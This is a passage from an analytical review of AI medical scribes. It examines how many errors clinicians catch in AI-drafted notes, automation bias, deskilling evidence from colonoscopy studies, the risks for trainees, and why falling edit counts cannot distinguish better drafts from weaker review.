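In the study of mock consultations, agreement between the GPs' counts of omissions was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a hospital's reviewers are about as consistent, 0.37 is a rough estimate of their reliability. Even an edit rate that tracked omissions perfectly would then correlate with one reviewer's counts at only about 0.61. Averaging the counts of five reviewers would raise the reliability to about 0.75 and the maximum correlation to about 0.87. A hospital with one reviewer per note could therefore find a modest correlation and wrongly conclude that its edit rate was of little use.

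If the same clinician edits and rates the draft, the correlation between edits and ratings can be too high, because neither measure reflects the errors that the clinician overlooks. At Davis and in Hawaii, clinicians judged drafts of their own visits, so even a perfect match between their edits and ratings would not have shown that they had found all the errors.

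## How many errors in drafts do clinicians catch?

In the studies that most closely resemble reviewing a draft, clinicians caught very roughly half of the errors. To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know which errors a draft contained before a clinician reviewed it, so they check the draft against a recording or plant the errors themselves. Few such studies have used AI drafts, and those were small, so much of the evidence comes from older dictation software and from experiments in which physicians received wrong diagnostic advice.

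### What review removed from dictated notes

*For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review works. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes that physicians at two US health care organizations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues compared all three versions with their own transcript of the recording and counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's care, directly or indirectly. In one case, the software turned 4 mg of Rapamune, which suppresses the immune system, into 4 mg of verapamil, a heart drug.

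| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The percentages above are shares of notes, not errors. Most of the fall came before physicians saw the text, when transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors. Physicians then removed about half of the 41 clinically significant errors that remained, and 29% of all remaining errors. The physicians' figures are net of any errors they introduced while editing.

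The physicians' share is more relevant to clinics with an ambient scribe, which usually have no transcriptionist. It may be too pessimistic, since the transcriptionists had already dealt with the most obvious errors, but the physicians had dictated the notes themselves and only had to recognize their own words. Some evidently didn't read closely, because 16 of the signed notes still contained the question marks that transcriptionists use where they can't make out a word. In three instances, the missing word was clinically significant.

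### Known errors in AI drafts

In Joshua Biro's 2025 experiment with drafted replies, primary care physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, so they corrected at most 55% to 65%. The true share is lower if they edited some drafts without fixing the error.

Physicians did better at catching an invented passage in one emergency department study. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one confabulation, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who wrote discharge notes with the drafts removed the passage, and the least experienced one left it in. One error is far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the case shows that review can catch a false statement that looks routine.

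The six omissions are harder to interpret, because a physician who didn't add a missing item may have noticed its absence and decided that it didn't matter. Of the 36 relevant notes that the same physicians had written without AI, 21 left out the same items. The detection rate for omissions therefore depends heavily on who decides what the note should have contained.

In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians reviewed AI summaries of medical texts and, without help, found 50.4% of the omissions. All three were co-authors, so they presumably knew that the test was about errors. A clinician busy with patients might well find fewer.

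### Why fluent text is hard to check

Some errors are obvious to anyone who reads the draft. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe in a cardiology clinic transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the blood pressure drug nebivolol as a phrase meaning "patient reports no fun". The same clinic caught a draft that read "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their cancer treatment to the cardiologist. This sentence is grammatical and medically sensible, so a reader can recognize the error only if they know that the cardiologist gave no such advice.

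That knowledge usually comes from memory, which is less reliable at the end of the day than just after the visit. The physicians who dictated notes in 2016 typically signed them about a day after the text came back. Reading the draft can also distort memory. Psychologists have long known that people who read a misleading account of an event sometimes remember its false details as part of the event. Clinicians are probably no exception, though the effect may not be as large when they review notes of their own visits.

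A false statement can also go unnoticed because it is the kind of thing a note normally contains. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that two of the three commercial scribes they had audited included physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The clinician on the call could work out that no examination had taken place, but someone reading the signed note a year later might not.

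Omissions are more common than false statements, making up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three audits that Fox and colleagues cite. They can be hard to notice because another part of the note may mention the missing fact. When Fox and colleagues mapped the facts in a set of complete notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. A draft can therefore leave a finding out of the examination section but refer to it in the assessment, and a reader who sees the reference may assume that the finding is properly recorded.

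Sometimes only the original clinician could supply the missing information. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an online post by a rehabilitation clinician who received a well-written AI discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the patient's drugs, which were already in the medication record, but left out what the reader needed: the reasons for an unusual combination of painkillers and for the dose of an anticonvulsant, and whether the patient had had a seizure.

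It is less clear whether clinicians are worse at catching omissions than false statements, as *For the record* suggests. In an experiment by Biro's team, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. The difference is much clearer for language models. Fox and colleagues tested how reliably models scored a flawed note below its correct version, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The models reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

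A false statement may be more dangerous than an omission. A study summarized in *For the record* classed 44% of invented sentences as capable of major harm, compared with 16.7% of omissions. A hospital that judged its reviewers only by the total number of errors they caught would miss this difference.

### When the software is wrong

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of it: people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. A clinician reviewing an AI draft would show the first by keeping a false statement and the second by not adding a missing one. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias with diagnostic advice, because they can decide in advance when the software will be wrong.

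*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known medical experiment, which predates today's scribes. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback on X-rays reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

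Physicians are also vulnerable to wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

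With error-free recommendations, physicians scored an average of 84.9% for their reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. With flawed recommendations, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%. If these averages cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three without planted errors, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points. Physicians who received flawed advice would then have reached the right diagnosis in about six out of ten of those cases.

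Automation bias does not explain all of that gap. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so physicians who received a wrong recommendation also lacked the help of a correct one. Some of them might have misdiagnosed the same patients if they had worked alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by asking for the physician's own answer first. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites its sources, and could revise their own. CORA raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the original answer in 31 of these (65%).

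Wrong or mediocre advice can even be a useful starting point. In a late 2025 study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 critical care physicians chose fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients in up to six difficult invented cases. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment from a real model that often performed poorly on such cases. If they had always followed it, they would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time, but they did so 56.3% of the time. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference between 47.1% and 56.3% could be due to chance.

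The advice did influence the physicians. They chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they couldn't see the recommendation, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor. But they often adjusted poor recommendations slightly, for example by changing the amount of fluid, and these choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further from the recommendation. A few participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

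Errors in a visit note could be easier or harder to catch than errors in any of these tasks. The clinician attended the visit and so has information that the model doesn't. However, a clinician reviewing a draft often has only memory to check it against, while the physicians in the dermatology and sepsis experiments had the full case in front of them. CORA's users also committed to an answer before they saw the software's, whereas a clinician using a scribe usually sees the draft first.

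### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, such as a weapon in X-rays of luggage. If the same is true of clinicians who read draft notes, they will catch a smaller share of errors as drafts get better and errors become rarer.

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a study in which 70% of scribe drafts contained at least one error. Serious errors are much rarer. The study that classed 44% of invented sentences as capable of major harm found that invented sentences made up 1.47% of the text, so about one sentence in 155 was an invention that could cause major harm. The experiments with planted errors used far higher rates. The software was wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms, and in half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. Participants who notice a few errors may start looking for more, so clinicians may catch a smaller share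 of errors in everyday work than in the experiments.

Bala (2026), an analyst connected with a medical billing company, argues in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* that physicians would stay alert if an AI scribe were wrong half the time, but tend to skim when it is right 95% of the time. Bala cites the notes that physicians in the Davis pilot left unedited, but many of those may have needed no changes.

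A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean a worse record, either. Call the share of errors that the clinician fails to correct the miss rate. Then

signed errors after ÷ signed errors before = (draft errors after ÷ draft errors before) × (miss rate after ÷ miss rate before)

Suppose a clinic's drafts contain 100 errors a month and clinicians catch 80, so 20 reach the record. The vendor then improves the model, and the drafts contain only 25 errors a month. If clinicians check less carefully and catch only 40% of these, 15 reach the record, fewer than before. The number would exceed the original 20 only if clinicians caught less than 20% of the errors.

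The potential for harm is even lower if clinicians already miss half of the errors. The miss rate can then at most double, so a vendor that halves the number of errors in drafts cannot increase the number that reach the record. Those errors could still become more serious. A vendor might remove the garbled drug names that readers notice anyway and leave the plausible false statements, which clinicians would then have less reason to look for.

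### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Clinicians who check a reliable tool less than an unreliable one are not necessarily biased. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × harm it would prevent > cost of the check

Less checking makes sense when errors are less likely. A physician who compares every drug dose with the chart but skims the paragraph about the patient's hobbies is probably using their time well. Automation bias means checking less than the risk warrants, for example by skimming the doses too because the last hundred were right.

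Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 health professionals at a Romanian hospital. Fifty-six used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT. On average, these users said they checked 70.3% of its output line by line before adding it to the record, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. Thirty-six of the 56 had come across an error that could have affected a patient. The average doesn't show whether the users skipped routine letters or texts that merely looked finished, and they may have overstated how carefully they check.

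The clinician's idea of a reasonable check may also differ from the patient's, because the clinician spends the extra minutes and the patient bears most of the harm from an error. Official guidance mostly doesn't allow for this trade-off. *Regulating the drafting fiction* finds that guidance documents on scribes agree that clinician verification is the main safeguard, though they define verification differently. One Australian document requires the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". Taken literally, this means checking everything in the draft and looking for omissions, however reliable the scribe is.

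### Time to review

Checking everything takes time. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a clinician with 20 visits a day would spend an hour and a half editing, even though many hospitals buy scribes to reduce the time clinicians spend on notes.

*Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* argues that when managers expect AI to speed up care, clinicians can have too little time to supervise it. Its clearest example is a study of judges who were supposed to read each case file and reach their own conclusion before comparing it with the software's suggestion. Under time pressure, they often followed the suggestion without reviewing the file separately. A clinician who is behind schedule can take a similar shortcut by signing a complete draft without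 reviewing it.

The difficulty of a check probably matters as much as the time the clinician has. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. A dose is easy to verify if the medication list is on the same screen, but a clinician who has to find the right minute in a recording is likely to put off the check.

Researchers still largely have to infer how time and fatigue affect detection rates. The NYU residents had three minutes to edit each hospital summary, but Small and colleagues had no comparison group with more time. Stoiacovici and colleagues measured emotional exhaustion, but they used it to compare people who used AI regularly with people who didn't. They did not test whether exhausted users check less. A hospital could test both effects by giving clinicians drafts with the same planted errors early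 and late in a shift, with different time limits.

### Warnings, training and explanations

Telling clinicians to be careful doesn't seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even when told the system was unreliable. A general warning doesn't identify which statement to doubt. If it appears above every draft, clinicians will probably stop reading it, as they do with many drug-interaction alerts.

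In the Pakistani trial, the planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors.

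### Links from a sentence to its source

Linking each sentence of a note to the relevant part of the transcript seems more promising, because the clinician can then confirm a dose in seconds. But clinicians may trust a sentence just because it has a link. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that the mere presence of citations can give readers a false sense of validation, and that health professionals may not have time to check them.

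The physicians who used CORA judged whether its sources supported its answer. When they were wrong at first and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one source supported it, and in 34.0% if they thought none did. Apparent support also made CORA's mistakes more persuasive. When the physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

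These figures don't prove that the links caused the mistakes. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign which answers had convincing sources. Every physician saw the sources, so the experiment can't show how they would have treated the same answers without them. Questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may also have been harder. Physicians had some reason to rely on sources, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others.

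Unlike a link to a dermatology textbook, a link to a visit transcript only has to show whether someone said something, which the clinician can judge quickly. But links can't help much with omissions, because a sentence missing from the draft has no link.

### Flags and checklists

To help with omissions, software has to start from the source rather than the draft. Bedi and colleagues' system, CARE, uses a language model to rate how important each source sentence is and how likely the summary is to omit it. CARE flags sentences that score high on both, as well as statements in the summary that the source doesn't seem to support. Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds for flagging on documents with known errors, so that the average share of omissions left unflagged should stay below a chosen limit, such as 15%.

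The three clinicians identified 50.4% of omissions without the flags and 60.3% with them, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The reported figure of 79.0% for assisted reviews also counts omissions that the software flagged but the clinicians didn't identify. Reviews took no longer with the flags. These results are encouraging for such a small test, but the 79.0% figure is realistic only if clinicians would act on every correct flag.

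Clinicians would also have to read the incorrect flags. With the limit at 15%, CARE flagged 29.3% of the source sentences in a set of visit conversations. For discharge summaries at one institution, it flagged 65.7% of the source sentences, or about 236 per patient, and reviewing that many is nearly the same as rereading the chart. Flags for unsupported statements were much more manageable, covering between 8% and 24% of the sentences in the summaries, depending on the type of document. In a separate check, these flags included 88% of the false sentences that clinicians had identified.

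Fox and colleagues found that language models detect omissions better when they first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. But their two versions of this method wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of complete notes and detected only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with an omission, so neither could replace a clinician who remembers the visit.

The same approach might help people, since "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" is easier to answer than "Is anything missing?" *VERIFY* (Nawab, 2026) proposes a six-item checklist for physicians to use before they sign a scribe's note, but reports no test of whether it helps them catch more errors. A clinician could also write down the diagnosis, medication changes and next steps before opening the draft. This would take perhaps half a minute, and the clinician could then compare the draft with a list it had not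 influenced.

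## Do review and skill weaken as clinicians keep using the tools?

Experiments with planted errors usually last a single session, so they can't show whether clinicians check AI drafts less carefully after six months than in the first week. A fall in edits over those months doesn't prove that they do, because clinicians also get better at using the tools.

### Learning, habituation and deskilling

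Clinicians who learn to work with a scribe get better drafts from it. Some at Irvine describe findings aloud. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes other habits: stating the patient's past medical history for the recording, announcing the next topic, and pausing the tool during the physical exam. It also reports that keen users adapted their note templates to fit the tool's output. A clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* said that results depend on "how you script it and how well you understand the AI".

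Habituation, by contrast, changes how clinicians read. A physician who has found nothing serious in the last fifty drafts expects the next one to be fine and reads it faster. The physician can still find an error, and probably would if a colleague warned that this draft contained one. A warning would not be enough for a deskilled physician, who stopped writing plans long ago and might read every line without noticing that the plan gives no reason for stopping a drug.

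| Change | Edits | Review time | Signed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Fall, because drafts contain fewer errors | Falls | Fall |
| Habituation | Fall, because clinicians overlook more errors | Falls | Rise |
| Deskilling | Fall, because clinicians no longer recognize some errors | May not change | Rise |

These predictions assume that nothing else changes, but learning and habituation probably happen together. Suppose a clinic's drafts contain 100 errors in the first month and clinicians correct 60 of them. A year later, clinicians speak more clearly for the recording, so the drafts contain only 70 errors, but clinicians now catch 40% of them instead of 60%. Corrections fall from 60 to 28, while the number of errors left in signed notes barely changes, from 40 to 42, because weaker review offsets the improvement in the drafts.

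Experienced clinicians may also learn where a scribe tends to make errors and check those places first. They could then spend less time on each draft without missing more of them.

### Following the same clinicians for months

No published study appears to have followed the same clinicians for months and counted the errors in their signed notes. The closest studies track edits and time.

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, followed 1,868 physicians at a US academic health network as they gained access to Abridge's scribe between May 2024 and November 2025. Compared with their first month, physicians were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep an AI note in months two to five, and about 12 points more likely in months six to twelve. The share of AI text they left unchanged also rose with experience, though the average stayed at roughly 80%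 to 90% throughout. They spent less time writing notes once they got access, and less still after the first three months.

Aslim and colleagues call this "deepening reliance" and interpret it as physicians learning to use the scribe well, but habituation would produce the same figures. The physicians also rated the notes slightly higher over time, which could mean that the drafts improved or that the physicians read them less critically. Only comparing the notes with recordings could have shown which explanation was right, and the network keeps its recordings for just 30 days.

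In Sweden, editing hardly changed. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two months of use with later use among 1,295 clinicians. Median editing time went from 84.0 to 84.5 seconds, and the share of notes with no recorded edits went from 42.4% to 41.2%. The figures for the whole period, 93 seconds and 37%, lie outside both ranges, so the comparison must have selected or weighted the notes differently. The clinicians had received about five hours of training, so they may have done much of their learning before the measurements began.

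The stable figures are some evidence against a rapid decline in review, but the software timed only the interval between a clinician's first and last edit. It didn't count a minute spent reading a draft before changing one word. A clinician who stopped reading carefully but kept making the usual style changes would look just as thorough as before. Sanmark and colleagues also couldn't tell whether clinicians had used the notes without edits, discarded them, or edited them later in the health record.

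The Spanish network's similarity scores were flat for 16 months too. But Alcázar-Peral and colleagues report that the number of clinicians using the scribe each month grew from 45 to a peak of 4,633, and that the network updated the speech and language models during that time. With so many new users, the average could have stayed flat even if the early users had begun to check less.

In a small palliative care pilot described in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, two resident physicians graded their scribe's drafts over time. One resident's grades for organization and usefulness rose significantly, but neither resident's grades for accuracy did. Two people are far too few to generalize from, but the result illustrates how practice could reduce edits by making drafts tidier without making them more accurate.

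### The colonoscopy study

Direct evidence that medical AI causes deskilling is even scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?* found it in only one study, which was about colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the video and marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

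Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

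Before AI was introduced, the clinicians found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 31% lower than before its introduction.

The patients may have changed in ways that this adjustment missed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. This possible change in the patients seems a more serious problem than fatigue. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that fatigue could explain the result,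 since the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and if these replaced screening ones, the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less.

The results on days with AI raise further doubts. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, compared with 28.4% before they had any software, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the endoscopists had only lost the ability to work unaided, one would expect their rate with AI to be higher than before. Part of the fall may be due to something that affected all the colonoscopies, such as a different mix of patients. Alternatively, the endoscopists may have searched less carefully whether or not the software was on.

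The endoscopists found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. So there is no sign that they were missing more of these growths, although the growths were too rare for the study to rule it out.

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience can lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists had changed their habits instead. An experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, supports this idea. Endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. If the endoscopists kept this habit on days without AI, they would have found fewer adenomas even though their skill was intact.

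A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the effect lasts. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma.

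| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did clearly worse after the software was taken away. The experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That makes a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The software hadn't helped the experienced group, so they may never have relied on it.

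Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the endoscopists were still using AI on other days. In their reply to letters about the study, three of the Polish researchers describe it as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials. The reply appeared alongside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. I read the study as a sign that working habits can change within months, but only as weak evidence that skills disappear.

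### From polyps to notes

Endoscopists and clinicians reviewing notes both look for something that is usually absent, and both can become less watchful when software seems to be doing the checking. The Polish result therefore makes it somewhat more plausible that clinicians review notes less carefully as they keep using AI scribes.

It is weaker evidence about deskilling, because the two tools take over different tasks. Detection software does part of the search, while a scribe writes the note and leaves the clinician to check it. An endoscopist working without AI is more like a physician writing a note from scratch than one reviewing a draft. Scribe users also still question and examine patients and choose treatments, so they keep using much of the knowledge that a careful review requires.

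Clinicians are most at risk of losing the skills they use mainly while writing, such as the reasoning Yazdany does as she writes her own assessment and plan. A physician who accepts a drafted assessment at every visit might get worse at noticing a missing diagnosis. Chen, Leung and Bajra (2026), in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, suggest that writing in one's own style helps a clinician recall the patient. If so, a clinician who hands over the writing might also remember less of the visit when checking the draft.

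### Trainees

Medical students and junior doctors may be at greater risk than experienced clinicians, because they are still learning what a note should contain. Chen and colleagues, who teach or practise medicine, warn of "never-skilling", in which a trainee never acquires a skill because software performs the task from the start. To write a note, a student has to decide which findings matter and connect them to a diagnosis. This is slow and often frustrating, but educators think the effort makes the learning last.

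Chen and colleagues therefore want trainees to use AI scribes only after showing that they can write a good note unaided. Such a note should remind the clinician of their reasoning, inform colleagues, meet legal and billing requirements, and help the patient understand their care. Trainees should then learn to find omissions and invented statements in AI notes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that critics once said writing would weaken memory, and that medicine has since adapted to dictation, templates and copied text. They think AI may be different because it can also take over some of the reasoning. They concede that the long-term effects of scribes on trainees are unknown.

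In a trial at Yale, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied how medical students use AI notes. Each of 104 first-year students interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then wrote a note on the visit. Afterwards, 47 volunteers received an AI scribe's note of the same visit and could use it to revise their own. Senior students scored both versions on ten elements, from 0 to 100, without knowing which was which.

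The revised notes were about as good as the originals. Scores for the assessment, where a student's reasoning is most visible, averaged 79.3 before revision and 78.7 after. The clearest change was in the chief complaint, the line that states why the patient came, where the average score fell from 69.1 to 59.6. Full marks required the duration of the symptoms, which only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave in that line. Some students had apparently replaced a complete line with a shorter, incomplete one. With ten elements tested, one difference of this size could be due to chance, but the missing durations make a real decline plausible.

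Nine of the 12 students with the weakest original notes improved, while two-thirds of those with the strongest got worse. The scribe may have helped weaker students and distracted stronger ones, but part of this pattern would appear without any scribe, because unusually low and high scores tend to move towards the average on a second measurement.

The trial can't show whether scribes prevent students from learning to write notes. The students used the tool only once, after writing their own notes, whereas clinicians normally start from the AI draft. Talwalkar and colleagues chose this order to protect the students' own judgement, and think it may explain why the AI notes had so little effect. Ten of the 47 students agreed that regular use might reduce their ability to learn to write a good note.

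Keeping trainees away from scribes also has a drawback, because trainees will almost certainly use them later. Some evidence from colonoscopy is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it, although the study included only six people. In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better without it than they had been at the start.

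Trainees may also learn more from detection software than from a scribe. When the software marks a polyp that a trainee has overlooked, the trainee sees the mistake at once. A scribe's draft doesn't show trainees their mistakes unless they have written their own version to compare it with, as the Yale students had.

### Time for patients, and skills that may not be needed

Even if clinicians lose some skill at writing notes, the time and attention they save may help them care for patients better. In the Swedish study, 177 established users rated how present they felt with patients at 4.33 out of 5 with the scribe and 3.73 without it, though they gave both ratings from memory. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* were mostly positive about how scribes affected their engagement with patients, but many disliked how long the notes were and how much editing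 they needed. Better attention during the visit could also improve review, because a clinician who listened closely has more to check the draft against.

However, clinicians don't spend all of the saved time on the patients already in the room. The physicians in Aslim and colleagues' study added five or six appointments a month. A study of 8,581 clinicians, summarized in HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026), found that total time in the health record fell by 13.4 minutes for every 16 minutes saved on documentation, so clinicians spent some of the saved time on other computer work.

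Fuller notes don't guarantee more care either. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared more than 20,000 annual visits, about 5,000 of them with an AI scribe. The notes from the scribe visits recorded more psychiatric symptoms, but those visits were less likely to lead to an intervention for depression. Clinicians who use scribes may differ from those who don't, so the scribe may not be the cause. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that clinicians reliably act on what a scribe writes down.

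Van de Sande and colleagues argue that some loss of skill is acceptable. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn to other things, as people did with calculators. They consider the loss unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the tool is missing, working poorly or misleading.

For scribes, the argument is convincing for typing quickly or arranging a history under the right headings, but much less so for knowing what a note must contain. Clinicians need that knowledge to correct misleading drafts, which are routine. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI switched off and measure performance separately with and without it. A clinic with a scribe could ask each clinician to write an occasional note without a draft, then check whether the note still contains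 the reasoning and details a colleague would need.

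## When edits fall, how can better drafts be told from weaker review?

Clinicians make fewer edits when the drafts improve, but also when they check the drafts less carefully. A hospital can't tell which has happened from the edit count alone. The most direct way to find out is to audit a sample of notes.

### Why the edit count is not enough

Let p be the average number of errors in a draft, d the detection rate, and s the average number of changes that clinicians make for other reasons. Then, for each note,

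visible edits = p × d + s

signed errors = p × (1 − d)

Suppose 1,000 notes contain 200 errors and clinicians catch 70% of them. They correct 140 and miss 60. Some months later, clinicians correct only 70 errors in 1,000 notes. If the vendor has halved the errors to 100, clinicians still catch 70% and miss 30. If the drafts still contain 200 errors, clinicians now catch only 35% and miss 130. The hospital counts 70 corrections in both cases, but weaker review leaves more than four times as many errors in the record.

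Many cases fall between these two. Reviewers either correct or sign each error in a draft, so the number of signed errors is the number of draft errors minus the 70 corrected.

| Errors in 1,000 drafts | Errors corrected | Detection rate | Signed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 30 |
| 130 | 70 | 54% | 60 |
| 160 | 70 | 44% | 90 |
| 200 | 70 | 35% | 130 |

If the drafts contain 130 errors, the signed notes are as accurate as they were at the start. If the drafts contain fewer, the signed notes are more accurate, even if clinicians have become somewhat less careful. The hospital can therefore tell whether patients are better off without an exact count, as long as it knows that the drafts contain clearly more or clearly fewer than 130 errors.

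The edit log also includes style changes, s. If clinicians make 300 of these, total edits fall from 440 to 370. The total would fall by the same amount if clinicians made 70 fewer style changes and nothing else changed. Jeong and colleagues separate corrections of factual errors and omissions from edits that condense the text, make it more or less specific, or change how confident it sounds. A hospital could count only the corrections as a rough estimate of p × d, though this would still include corrections involving facts that the scribe had no way of knowing.

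The equations also leave out errors that clinicians introduce while editing. Auditors who read the signed version will find them, but should count them separately, because the clinician added these errors rather than missed them in the draft.

### Estimating the detection rate from an audit

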